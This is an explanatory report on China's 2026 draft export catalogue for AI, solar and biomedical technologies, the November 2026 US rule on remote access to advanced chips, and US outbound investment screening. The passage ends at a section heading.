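The 2026 draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, and AI makes up more than half of the draft. The ministries propose to prohibit exports of 14 of these technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to the ministry's answers to the press, published in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| Field | Technologies | Subjects | Examples |
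|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 23 | Large models, agents, computing clusters, information processing | AI-driven malicious code (prohibited); AI-assisted search for software flaws (restricted) |
| Solar power | 12 | Making polysilicon, wafers and cells | Perovskite and tandem modules (prohibited); polysilicon lines of 30,000 tonnes a year or more (restricted) |
| Biomedicine | 5 | Pathogens, cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs | Cell and gene therapy platforms (prohibited); discovery of new therapy targets (restricted) |

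The solar entries also cover the key machines that embody a listed technology. A ministry spokesperson said that solar know-how usually leaves China with a production line, as engineers install, adjust and upgrade it (Xie and Huang, 2026, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua). The catalogue doesn't normally cover products made with a listed technology, so finished solar panels remain unrestricted.

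In each field, the ministries still allow the trade that already earns Chinese companies money abroad. Solar manufacturers can still export panels. Drug companies can license many treatments to foreign partners without a permit or with an automatic one, provided they keep ownership. AI developers can still sell access to their models.

### The AI entries

An annex to the announcement contains the technical descriptions. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an English explainer, gives the codes and thresholds of several entries. Codes end in J for prohibited technologies (*jinzhi*) and X for restricted ones (*xianzhi*). Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) describes the prohibited entry for agents.

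| Technology | Status | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Core-data models (266501J) | Prohibited | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service |
| Agents for sensitive systems | Prohibited | High-performance agents wholly or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Malicious code | Prohibited | AI that generates and mutates it |
| Frontier models (266504X) | Restricted | Models that meet any one of three tests |
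| Advanced agents (266505X) | Restricted | At least 20-step task plans, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools |
| AI chip design (266506X) | Restricted | Designs at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters (266507X) | Restricted | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards |
| Software flaws | Restricted | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |

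**Training data.** Core data is the highest grade in China's Data Security Law of 2021. It covers data that bear on national security, vital parts of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. The next grade down, "important data", is much broader, and companies generally need a government security assessment before sending it abroad. The prohibition on exporting models trained on core data is clearly meant to protect that data, because users can sometimes get a model to repeat parts of its training text, and a foreign buyer might obtain some of the data this way. The prohibition probably matters less for public chatbots than for models built for ministries, power grids or the armed forces.

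The thresholds for advanced agents describe how a developer has set up a system more than how capable it is. An engineer can connect an agent to another hundred tools, or limit the system to 59 agents at a time, without retraining the underlying model. If an agent has to meet all three thresholds, as the summary of the annex suggests, a developer could bring an export version below them with a small software change. The ban on agents for sensitive systems is harder to avoid because it depends mainly on the intended use.

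**Clusters.** The clusters entry covers methods for making thousands of chips work together. Chinese companies have had to develop many of these methods themselves as they switch to domestic chips. In June 2026, the delivery company Meituan released a model with about a trillion parameters, trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The head of its model team said the engineers had struggled to get repeatable results from the chips and to keep them busy, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

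The entry's threshold of 10,000 cards would cover clusters well below the size that a company would want for training its largest models. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

**Cyber tools.** The ministries' draft bans exports of AI that writes malicious code and requires a licence for AI that finds flaws, to distinguish attack from defence. The two abilities are hard to separate in a general-purpose model, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. The title of the malicious-code entry refers to technology for generating such code, but a model sold as a coding assistant may have the same ability. An exporter would want to know whether the ban depends on what the model can do or on what its developer built it for.

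### Three tests for a frontier model

A model falls under the restricted entry for frontier models if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure is the one that the US government had used in its AI Diffusion Rule. On its own, it would miss many large Chinese models. Take a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

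6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

This is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, yet the model needs a licence because of its size. The developer would have to train it on about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with so few active parameters. By comparison, Alibaba trained the Qwen model behind Sea-Lion v4, a Singaporean language model, on 36 trillion.

The example counts all the parameters in the weights. Neither Token Runner nor *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, mentions a distinction between total and active parameters in the draft. The size test probably refers to total parameters, since developers normally give a model's size that way. Counting only active parameters would also make the test nearly redundant. A model with 2 trillion active parameters would reach 10^26 operations after only 8.3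 trillion training tokens, so almost any such model would already meet the training-compute test.

Four invented models show how the tests work together, if the size test counts all parameters:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | World rank | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 25th | Yes, by size |
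| 1.5 trillion | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | 14th | Yes, by compute |
| 600 billion | 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | 8th | Yes, by rank |
| 600 billion | 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | 15th | No |

At least one Chinese model was already over the size limit when the draft appeared. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Kimi K3 is exempt from the draft controls only because the ministries exclude technology that is already public.

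Ranking is the most direct measure of ability and covers small models that perform unusually well, but it is also the hardest to apply. Public leaderboards test different skills and often disagree, and a model's rank can change within days when a competitor releases something better. A model could rank eighth when its developer signs a contract and twelfth when the developer delivers it. Because the test applies at the time of export, the developer would no longer need a licence on grounds of rank, but couldn't have known this when negotiating.

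Like the American threshold, China's ranking test adjusts as other models improve. But the limits on compute and size are fixed, so they will cover a larger number of ordinary models each year unless the ministries raise them. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

### Handing over a model and serving it

When a journalist asked whether overseas sales of AI would count as exports, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A company moves the technology abroad if it copies a model's weights to a server in Germany, but not if it answers a foreign customer's requests from a data centre in China.

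| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells API access, or offers a website, app or online software | Not covered |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's device | Not covered |
| Installs it in the company's own data centre abroad | Covered, but may get an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Covered |
| Publishes the weights | Covered, but gets an automatic licence |

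MOFCOM says companies with an automatic licence could essentially export as soon as they declare the transaction. MOFCOM would offer the same treatment for some other exports that Chinese developers depend on, such as sending a chip design to a foreign factory or doing joint research abroad. Without that exception, the entry for chip design could have cut Chinese designers off from the foreign factories that make their chips.

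MOFCOM's position on API access is close to the one in BIS's older advisory opinions. It is much clearer than American law has been since June 2026, because MOFCOM answered the question publicly and in general terms. But the answer applies only to restricted models. A company with a core-data model cannot rely on it, and the prohibited entry specifically mentions models offered as a service.

The exemption for lightweight versions doesn't follow from the spokesperson's main principle, since the weights of a model on a phone abroad have left China. The ministry may have judged that a model small enough for a phone is too weak to matter. But it gave no size limit, and the device could also be a powerful workstation.

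Chinese developers often serve foreign users from data centres near them to reduce delays. Selling API access from Singapore would not itself need a licence, but first copying the model's weights to a data centre there would, because that is a local deployment. An automatic licence should make this a formality if the developer owns the data centre. It is less certain that a start-up renting servers from Amazon or Microsoft would get one. The spokesperson mentioned a company's own cloud and similar cases in which the risk is "relatively controllable", which might or might not include rented servers.

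The controls would most affect foreign customers that want to run a model on their own machines. A German bank, for example, may insist on this to keep its clients' data on its own systems. The bank could download any model with public weights, but the developer of a restricted, closed model would need an ordinary licence to supply it. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the draft could affect foreign businesses' access to key technologies.

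Automatic licences for publication would leave much the same gap as the Diffusion Rule's exemption for open-weight models. But MOFCOM would still learn of each release in advance, and it would have some room to delay a release because it wrote that the process would be "basically" immediate.

### The registration duty

Since 16 October, a company has had to register on MOFCOM's website before exporting any technology in the annex. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company:

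- transfers ownership of a technology abroad, for example by selling a patent,
- licenses a technology in China for use abroad,
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology, or
- receives a notice from MOFCOM that it must register.

The company has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. It reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also count, so a company that was still installing a model for a foreign customer on that date had to register.

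The announcement requires exporters to register, not to obtain a licence, and gives no procedure for refusing a registration. Until the catalogue changes, registering is the only new requirement even for the 14 technologies whose export the ministries want to ban, although other laws may already forbid some of those exports. MOFCOM said it wanted to learn what companies were exporting, improve its management and guard against risks. Registration also gives officials early notice of foreign takeovers such as Meta's purchase of the agent company Manus, which the Chinese government had ordered undone in April.

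DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax registered within a week. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported the registrations on 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that its registration covered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The announcement does not explicitly list publication, but an open-weight model comes with a licence that lets people abroad use it, and MiniMax evidently decided that this brought publication within the announcement's scope.

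The duty has not stopped large releases. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open-weight model in the world.

### Safety, leverage or keeping companies at home

MOFCOM describes the revision as routine and says that it is "not aimed at any particular country, region or entity", in Token Runner's translation. It mainly cites safety, arguing that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against power grids, defence systems or government networks. The spokesperson said that China wanted to keep AI under human control, and pointed out that other major economies also have export controls.

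These reasons explain the bans on malicious code and core-data models well, but the frontier-model entry less well. A foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through an API, where the developer can watch for misuse, or download it if the developer had published it under an automatic licence. The entry would mainly restrict private sales of closed models to known customers, which are probably the least dangerous way for a model to spread.

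Some observers see the draft as a move against the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as the latest step to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital in its competition with Washington. Chinese scholars have also studied how such controls could pressure other countries. A team that includes a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering listed 63 technologies that China might withhold from the United States and its allies. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) quotes the first author as calling the work "only an academic-level exploration".

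China would have more leverage in solar power than in AI. Foreign manufacturers that want to build modern solar factories depend heavily on Chinese methods and machines. In AI, American closed models are stronger than Chinese ones, and foreign users already hold copies of many Chinese open-weight models. A threat to withhold the next version would worry companies that have built products on Chinese weights, but they could keep using the old version while they looked for another supplier.

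The draft fits better with a wish to keep companies and their technology in China. According to a July Financial Times report, summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), MOFCOM was consulting AI and semiconductor companies about controls. The report also described proposals on foreign takeovers of companies that make agents. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts as saying that China used to rely on imported technology but now exports it too, so it needs to keep core technologies from leaving.

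On this reading, the treatment of services makes sense because API sales bring in foreign revenue and leave the model, the engineers and the company in China. A start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore and transferred its agent technology to the new company would need a licence if the agent met the thresholds. The catalogue controls technology, so it would not stop an engineer from taking a job abroad, but it would make it harder for a company to leave with its most valuable work.

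The draft is milder than the July reports suggested. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access to closed and open-weight models, possibly including unreleased ones. In October they did not limit that access, and they promised automatic licences for open releases. MOFCOM says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, which may explain the change, though neither side has described their discussions.

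### After the comment period

MOFCOM asked for public comment on the technologies, thresholds, controls and exceptions. It did not promise to publish the responses, and it set no date for the final catalogue. The ministries can still change any of the figures, so a developer planning a model for 2027 does not yet know whether it will need a licence.

Official enthusiasm for open-weight models has continued since the comment period ended on 15 November. On 21 November, People's Daily celebrated ten billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide and praised them as a cheap way for developing countries to get advanced AI. The article did not mention the catalogue. If the final version follows the same policy, the ministries are more likely to keep the automatic licences for publication than to remove them.

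## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

China's draft catalogue would let Chinese companies sell foreigners online access to their models. A month after the draft appeared, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips that they rent in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and has three main parts. It requires a licence for chips that a data centre uses to provide Chinese-owned customers with more than a set amount of computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

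The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is already in force, but companies and governments can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

### Renting chips abroad

Since 2023, sellers have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. This requirement did not clearly stop a Malaysian or Japanese company from buying the chips and renting them remotely to a customer in Shanghai. Under BIS's old advisory opinions on remote computing, US export controls did not bar data centres from renting chips to customers who could not have imported them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

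Chinese companies made considerable use of this. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes several cases:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science, according to a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025.
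- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.
- Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for the use of 15,000 B200 chips.

The United States does not license Blackwell chips for sale to China, so these tenants were renting better hardware than they could legally import. Tan wrote in May 2026 that such rentals were "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States. Chinese companies probably preferred data centres in other countries because American agencies have more power to collect intelligence at home.

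### What section 744.24 requires

BIS put the new control on rentals in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chip to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The control also covers customers whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. It includes Hong Kong because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The control applies wherever the data centre is. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may still allow some large rentals.

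The control also covers computers that contain the chips, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory shipped separately. US law normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a server built abroad with an American chip is still controlled.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A server supplier that sees a Chinese tenant's name in a data centre's business plan has knowledge, and one that refuses to look at the plan may have it too. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

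**The threshold.** At about 15,800 TPP for each Nvidia H100, the number of chips that reaches the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5.

A data centre therefore comes under the control if a customer uses at least 760 H100s, which would fill 95 standard eight-chip servers, or at least 334 B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million TPP, which is 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's chips come to about 83 million TPP if they are as fast as the B200.

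The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could match the training compute of DeepSeek's V3, a strong 2024 model, in a little over four months. A Chinese start-up can therefore still do useful work on rented chips without anyone needing a licence.

BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the rule by putting 500 chips in each of ten buildings and connecting them by fibre.

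The linking test limits training more effectively than everyday use. Chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, so a developer needs them in one place or in closely connected places. When chips are answering users' questions, each group can work alone. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would have 7,000 chips without crossing the threshold at any of them. It would struggle to train a single model on all of them, but it could serve many customers.

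It is less clear whether chips used by several Chinese customers in one building count together. In the rule's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers once to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". An operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each using 400 H100s, would be wise to count all 800 and assume it is over the limit.

### One data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre near Johor Bahru with 2,000 H100s, which it bought before the rule. Its only customer with Chinese owners is a software company in Singapore whose parent is in Shenzhen. The customer rents 700 chips, or 11.06 million TPP, so the operator doesn't need a licence to serve it.

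In March 2027 the customer asks for 200 more chips, which would bring its total to 900. The operator has spare chips, so nobody ships or sells anything. But 900 chips come to 14.22 million TPP, and BIS treats the change from a permitted use to one above the threshold as a transfer within Malaysia. The operator must get a licence before it provides the extra capacity, even if it bought its chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

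| What the Chinese-owned customer rents | Computing power | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in Johor | 11.06 million TPP | No |
| 900 H100s in Johor | 14.22 million TPP | Yes |
| 450 in Johor and 450 in a linked centre | 14.22 million TPP together | Yes |
| 450 in Johor and 450 in an unlinked centre | 7.11 million TPP in each | No |
| 900 H100s, only for recommending products | 14.22 million TPP | No |

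The rule would apply in the same way if a Malaysian reseller rented the 900 chips and passed them on to the Singapore company, because it also covers indirect access. The operator would have difficulty detecting this, since the contract would name only the reseller. It would have to ask which company was the final user and who owned that company.

### Existing services and recommender systems

If the Johor operator had already been renting out 900 chips before the rule appeared, it would have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Without one, it could "face future export restrictions". For most operators this probably means trouble buying their next generation of chips, a serious threat because hardware ages quickly. But many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan, so an operator that fails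 to get a licence may have to choose between breaking a contract and losing its supply. BIS separately gave 30 days of conditional relief to some shipments already on their way.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. It said these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption matters to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, whose shopping and video services depend on such systems.

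The exemption is hard to police because a customer can use the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, though they are technically able to. A provider relying on the exemption will need some evidence of how customers use the chips, such as a contractual promise backed by records from its own systems, and customers may object to being monitored.

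### The licence requirement for five countries

The second part of the rule sets licence requirements by a chip's destination. BIS restored the requirements that had applied to several groups of countries before the AI Diffusion Rule. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

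This licence requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips or how many they use. A Thai cloud company that serves only Thai hospitals needs a licence for its H100s unless an exception applies. A buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States needs no licence, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. That exclusion covers only this licence requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must still count the chips it rents to Chinese-owned customers.

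| Data centre | Customers | Five-country requirement | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Local | Licence | None |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese-owned, 900 H100s | Licence | Licence |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Local | Reports only | None |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese-owned, 900 H100s | Reports only | Licence |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Chinese-owned, 900 H100s | None | Licence |
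| American-owned, in Virginia | Chinese-owned, 900 H100s | None | Apparently none |

The last row shows the rule's largest gap. BIS controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that stays in Virginia involves none of these. Before the rule appeared, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed, would let BIS control remote access to chips both abroad and in the United States.

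The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who have to wait for a licence and may not get one. There is a security reason for it, since US authorities can demand records from an American company and punish it much more easily than a small firm in Bangkok. But it also directs business to companies that were already investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

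### Chip designers and foundries

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips might design its own and have them made in Taiwan by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. BIS had dealt with this in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that any chip made with an advanced process was a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved or authorised the designer, or if a trusted factory or packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion).

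The November rule removes some of these options for designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS aimed the change at designers in places where advanced chips need a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. A Singaporean company that designs phone chips may therefore find it harder to prove to a foundry that its product is not an AI chip. BIS says it wants to oversee companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

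### Why the rule does not depend on access to models

The June 2026 order to Anthropic raised the question of whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. BIS did not need to answer that question in November, because the licence requirement in section 744.24 applies to exporting a chip, re-exporting it or changing its use within a foreign country, and BIS already had authority over all three. The tenant's remote access matters only because it determines what the chip is used for.

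For this reason, the rule is on firmer legal ground than the June letter. It also leaves most of the old advisory opinions in place. In Wiley's reading, BIS has narrowed but not overturned its position that cloud computing is not an export. A bank in Shanghai that pays for answers from an American model also uses computing power, but an ordinary customer needs far fewer than 760 chips, and most such models run in data centres in the United States. BIS would need another legal basis to restrict access to a model itself.

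### Smuggling and the Megaspeed inquiry

The legal rental of chips is well documented, but evidence of diversion comes mainly from criminal cases, many of them untested in court. The Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In one case, in November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with a scheme to send Nvidia chips, including about 400 A100s, an older model, to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

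The most prominent inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of describing the open investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. By their account, Commerce noticed suspicious activity and began investigating possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement mentions no charges against Megaspeed and refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

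A week later BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Licence applications for any item bound for them face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or might become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

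If Megaspeed did divert chips to China, it broke rules that existed long before November 2026. The inquiry therefore supports better checks on buyers, which the five-country requirement provides, more than it supports the new control on rentals. It also raises doubts about how quickly officials act. Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the Entity List notice, and Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged how Commerce handled restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

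### Objections and replies

Supporters in Congress welcomed the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years. The basic argument is that it makes little sense to refuse a company a chip but let it use the same chip remotely. Most objections are to BIS's approach.

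Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how BIS selected the five countries. Tencent's deal was in Japan, which is not among them. BIS can reply that Tencent was renting, which section 744.24 now covers everywhere, while the list of countries is meant to stop chips from disappearing. That concern explains the inclusion of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where the Entity List additions and the Florida case give it some public support. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain because the country is not in the Megaspeed listings or the best-known rental cases. Like the Diffusion Rule's list of partners, the new list would be easier to defend if BIS published its evidence for each country.

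Tan notes that the US Government Accountability Office has found that BIS already has trouble checking whether exporters comply with its hardware rules. Rentals are harder to check than shipments. A Chinese company can use shell companies to hide who owns a customer, connect through another country or divide its work among several providers. The government replies that data centres have to do most of the checking and have a strong reason to do it, because they will want more American chips. The Commerce and Justice departments also say that monetary penalties in export control cases are 18 times as high as under the previous administration. Larger penalties should make big operators more careful because they have assets to lose, but they will do less to deter a shell company that closes after one sale.

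**Earlier deployments.** In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also made claims about the legal status of data centres that had served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". The disagreement probably depends on what it means for a chip to be "for" a Chinese company. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) used that word when it confirmed on 31 May that the 2023 requirement still applied. On a broad reading, chips that a Malaysian operator bought to serve a Chinese tenant were for the tenant, so their seller had needed a licence all along.

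Operators have good arguments against that reading. BIS had told the industry for years that renting out computing power was not an export, and in the same guidance it said that, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using their chips. BIS would also have had less need to write section 744.24 if the older rule already covered rentals. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that a Government Accountability Office decision on the Diffusion Rule had compounded the confusion over what BIS was enforcing. If that reading is right, an operator that built a data centre around a Chinese customer in 2025 could face penalties for past conduct as well as a new licence requirement.

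**Other suppliers.** Compliance costs money, and foreign data centres may find Chinese chips less trouble. Rented server space in Southeast Asia is expected to grow 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years, so data centres' choices there will affect which country's technology the region uses. For now, Chinese chipmakers have few AI chips to export, and data centres that want to train large models have no equal substitute for Nvidia's. This objection to the rule will become stronger as Chinese production grows, which will happen while five-year contracts signed today are still running.

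**Leverage and retaliation.** Tan describes cloud controls as leverage that Washington can use only once, and using it early might speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earths, and it controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing. If Chinese companies leave clouds that American agencies can monitor, those agencies may also lose a source of information about Chinese AI development. Outsiders cannot judge how valuable that information is.

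On the other hand, ending the rental of Blackwell chips makes licensed sales more attractive, because Chinese companies without access to better chips abroad have more reason to want H200s at home. This would give Washington more bargaining power. The two policies still treat similar cases differently. Under the January 2026 policy, ByteDance faces a presumption of denial for installing its own H200s in a Malaysian data centre, but another operator there would get case-by-case review if it applied to rent ByteDance the same chips.

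### The response abroad

Singapore's government has responded mainly to the Megaspeed case. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police have so far found no offence, but investigations continue and the government has agreed to further talks with Washington. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the authorities would enforce the law firmly if they found a breach (Fathima Zahra H, *Singapore probe into Nvidia-linked Megaspeed following US trade blacklist*, 2026). Singapore can point to its 2025 joint inspection with BIS as evidence that it does not ignore diversion.

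Malaysia had also acted before the rule, and since July 2025 has required a permit to export or tranship advanced AI chips of American origin. It is still on the list despite this permit system, as is Singapore despite its cooperation. Local data-centre companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand must now compete with exempt American ones. Tan had predicted that governments in the region would object to lost revenue and to American authority over buildings in their countries.

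All five governments have reason to be cautious in their objections. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond by restricting their exports to the United States, imposing further chip controls or lowering their status in the US export control system. There are no published criteria for removing a country from the list. The five governments can file comments until 19 January, about four weeks before the deadline for data centres that already serve large Chinese customers.

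## Investment and takeover screening: US outbound rules and Meta's purchase of Manus

A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent enough American chips can still seek American money by selling shares or the whole company. Governments control these deals too. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum computing or AI. China reviews foreign takeovers, and in April 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese engineers had founded and then moved to Singapore.

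The usual reason for controlling investment is that investors bring more than money. A venture capital firm may take a seat on the board, introduce customers and help hire senior staff. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposal for new rules, calls these "intangible benefits" and says they help companies succeed.

### The outbound investment rule

President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, and the U.S. Treasury (2024) rule implementing them took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised in the United States and anyone in the country. It covers their investments in businesses that have their headquarters, main place of business or place of incorporation in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A company elsewhere also counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens or companies own at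 least half of it.

The rule bans some investments and requires investors to report others. For chips, the ban uses the performance limits in the export control entry 3A090, and an investor in a company that designs slower chips only has to file a notice. Nearly all covered investments in quantum computing are off limits. For AI, the result depends on training compute and on what the system is for:

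| What the Chinese company develops | Result |
|---|---|
| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban |
| AI designed only, or intended by the company, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban |
| Other AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notice |
| Other AI designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among other purposes | Notice |
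| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notice |

Biological sequence data are records of DNA, RNA or proteins. The limit for models trained on these data is lower, presumably because such models are usually smaller than language models and could help someone design a dangerous organism.

The general ban starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 used in the AI Diffusion Rule and in China's draft catalogue. The threshold for a notice is much lower. A model with 7 billion active parameters passes it after about 2.4 trillion training tokens, so the notice requirement covers many small models.

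A company that builds a product on someone else's model counts as a developer only if it does work such as substantially modifying that model. This matters for agent companies, which often use other developers' models.

The rule exempts most passive investment. Americans can buy Chinese shares on a stock exchange, as long as they get no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder. They can also put up to $2 million into a venture fund as a passive partner, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use their money for a covered deal.

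An investor has several duties:

- **Inquiry.** It must make a "reasonable and diligent" effort to learn what the company does, for example by asking questions, seeking written assurances and checking databases.
- **Notice.** It must report a notifiable deal within 30 days of completion, including the price, the commercial reason, its stake and any board seats, and keep the supporting papers for ten years.
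- **Later discoveries.** If it learns afterwards that the deal was one the rule covers, it has 30 days to tell the Treasury.
- **Foreign subsidiaries.** It must report their notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent deals that the rule would forbid to the investor itself.

American executives at foreign companies may not direct a deal that would be illegal for an American to make, but they may recuse themselves from the decision.

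### A stake in a Chinese developer

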